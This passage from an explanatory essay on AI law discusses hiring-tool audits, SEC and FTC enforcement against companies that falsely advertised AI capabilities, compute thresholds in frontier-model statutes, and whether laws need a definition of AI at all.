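City officials accepted most of the recommendations and said they would interview employers and ask for demonstrations of their tools where appropriate. Demonstrations could help with the disputed cases, since an inspector can watch what a recruiter sees and does. If employers also had to publish a short explanation when they consider a tool exempt, applicants could at least distinguish an employer that uses no software from one that gives its software 33 percent of the weight.

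Illinois has gone further than requiring audits. Amendments in force since January 1, 2026 require employers to give notice when they use AI in employment decisions and forbid them to use it in a discriminatory way, according to Cunningham and Witt (2026). An employer can therefore break the law if its software has discriminatory effects, even if it has completed all the paperwork.

### Policing what companies say

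In March 2024 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American investment markets, announced settlements with two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions. Delphia had told clients that it used their data to make its AI better at predicting which companies were "about to make it big" (SEC 2024). The SEC found that Delphia did not have the capabilities it claimed. Global Predictions had called itself the "first regulated AI financial advisor". Both companies settled without admitting or denying the findings.

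Other authorities have brought similar cases. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, acted against DoNotPay, an online legal service, and Workado, which sold software for detecting AI-written text. Federal prosecutors in New York charged Albert Saniger, the founder of the shopping app Nate, with defrauding investors.

| Company | What it said | What the authorities alleged or found | What happened |
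|---|---|---|---|
| Delphia | Its AI learned from clients' data to pick investments | It didn't have the capabilities it described | Penalty of $225,000 in 2024 |
| Global Predictions | It was the first regulated AI financial adviser and offered expert AI forecasts | These claims were false | Penalty of $175,000 in 2024 |
| DoNotPay | It offered "the world's first robot lawyer" | It hadn't tested whether its chatbot performed as well as a lawyer | Payment of $193,000 and a notice to past customers |
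| Workado | Its detector was 98 percent accurate | A test on general text found 53 percent | An order in 2025 to stop making accuracy claims without evidence |
| Nate | Its AI completed online purchases automatically | Workers in the Philippines and elsewhere completed them by hand | Criminal and civil fraud charges in 2025 |

None of these cases required a general definition of AI. In the clearest example, Workado's, nobody needed to dispute that the detector was a machine-learning product, because the Federal Trade Commission only had to compare the advertised accuracy with the evidence. Guessing whether a person or a machine wrote each text would be right about half the time, so the detector's 53 percent accuracy was close to worthless. The company had developed the model for academic writing but also sold it for other kinds of text, which is a common way for a narrow tool to become unreliable.

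In DoNotPay's case, the important word was "lawyer". The commission's complaint was that the company had promised professional quality without checking for it.

Nate resembles ScaleFactor, the accounting start-up whose employees did much of the work by hand. Prosecutors accused Saniger of misleading investors who had put more than $40 million into Nate, and said that the app's real rate of automation was effectively zero. If that is true, the claim to use AI was false whether "AI" means a language model or a simple script.

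The cases against the two investment advisers come closer to the dispute over what counts as AI, because the regulator said the advisers had claimed to use AI when they hadn't. Davis Polk's *Investment Management & Funds Regulatory Update* (2024) likewise reports the allegation that neither company had developed the AI it promised. But Delphia had described a specific process in which client data improved its predictions. Investigators could check whether that process existed without deciding whether every statistical model is AI.

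It is harder to say whether a company misleads buyers by advertising a working logistic regression as "AI-powered", and none of the five cases settles this. The company could point out that OMB counts even such simple models as AI. A regulator would then do better to examine what the whole advertisement leads buyers to expect, and experiments on the label could be useful evidence.

Laws against false claims deal with unreliable tools more directly than any definition of AI does, because they let an agency compare a promised result with the actual one. They are much less useful when a company promises nothing. For example, an employer can buy bad résumé scores and never mention them to applicants, who then have no false statement to complain about. Enforcement also usually begins after people have paid for the product. A $175,000 penalty may not deter a company that hopes to raise millions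 by calling itself an AI business.

### Laws for the largest models

Some newer laws cover frontier models rather than everyday tools. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB-53) applies to general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act also concerns "frontier models".

A logistic regression with 20 inputs and 150,000 past borrowers might take about a billion operations to fit. California's threshold is about 100 quadrillion times higher. It also excludes the sepsis alert and COMPAS, although they can affect whether someone gets treatment or goes to prison.

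This exclusion makes sense because the frontier laws address catastrophic risks from very capable models. It does not mean that smaller systems are not AI, or that they are safe. Computing power is also only a rough guide to ability, since developers keep finding ways to get better results from less of it.

### When a law can do without a definition

At the end of the Aspen handbook of definitions, Garcia argues that in some cases lawmakers should not define AI or even mention it. Discrimination, unsafe products and deception existed before AI, and a law can forbid them whatever technology someone uses. Garcia also notes that many AI laws depend more on companion terms such as "consequential decision" than on their definition of AI. If those terms are enough to describe what the law should cover, a definition of AI only gives companies another term to dispute.

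Technology-specific laws can also become outdated. American telecommunications law was written for telephone networks that reserve a circuit for each call, which made it hard to classify networks that send data in packets. A definition of AI written before 2022 may be similarly hard to apply to chatbots. By contrast, the Algorithmic Accountability Act's list of techniques didn't need updating for generative AI, because it already covered any computation.

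The cases against DoNotPay and Workado support Garcia's argument, since general consumer protection law was enough. The argument is weaker for laws that require people to act before any harm occurs. A court can decide after the event whether an employer discriminated, but an employer that must commission an audit every year has to know beforehand which tools to audit. In New York City, discrimination law already applied to hiring software, but applicants and regulators rarely knew enough about the software to invoke that law. The city tried to get them this information, but in effect it let employers decide whether they had to supply it.

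Even then, the law may not need to define AI. A rule could require an audit of any numerical score an employer uses to rank applicants. That would be simpler than deciding whether the score is AI or how much it assists a recruiter. The rule would also cover some harmless spreadsheets, so lawmakers might exempt small employers or require less of simple scores, whose formulas anyone can inspect.

Congress needs a rough definition of AI to count the government's uses of it, fund research on it or put an official in charge of it. A broad and slightly imprecise definition is usually good enough for these purposes, because misclassifying a tool only makes a statistic or a budget line inaccurate. Misclassification is more serious when it determines whether a company has to test its product.

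American lawmakers can also now leave fewer details to regulators. In *Loper Bright* (2024), the Supreme Court ended courts' practice of deferring to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. OMB can still tell federal agencies how to fill in an inventory. But if a statute imposes duties on private companies and leaves "artificial intelligence" vague, a judge may have to decide whether a logistic regression qualifies, perhaps years after the companies needed to know.
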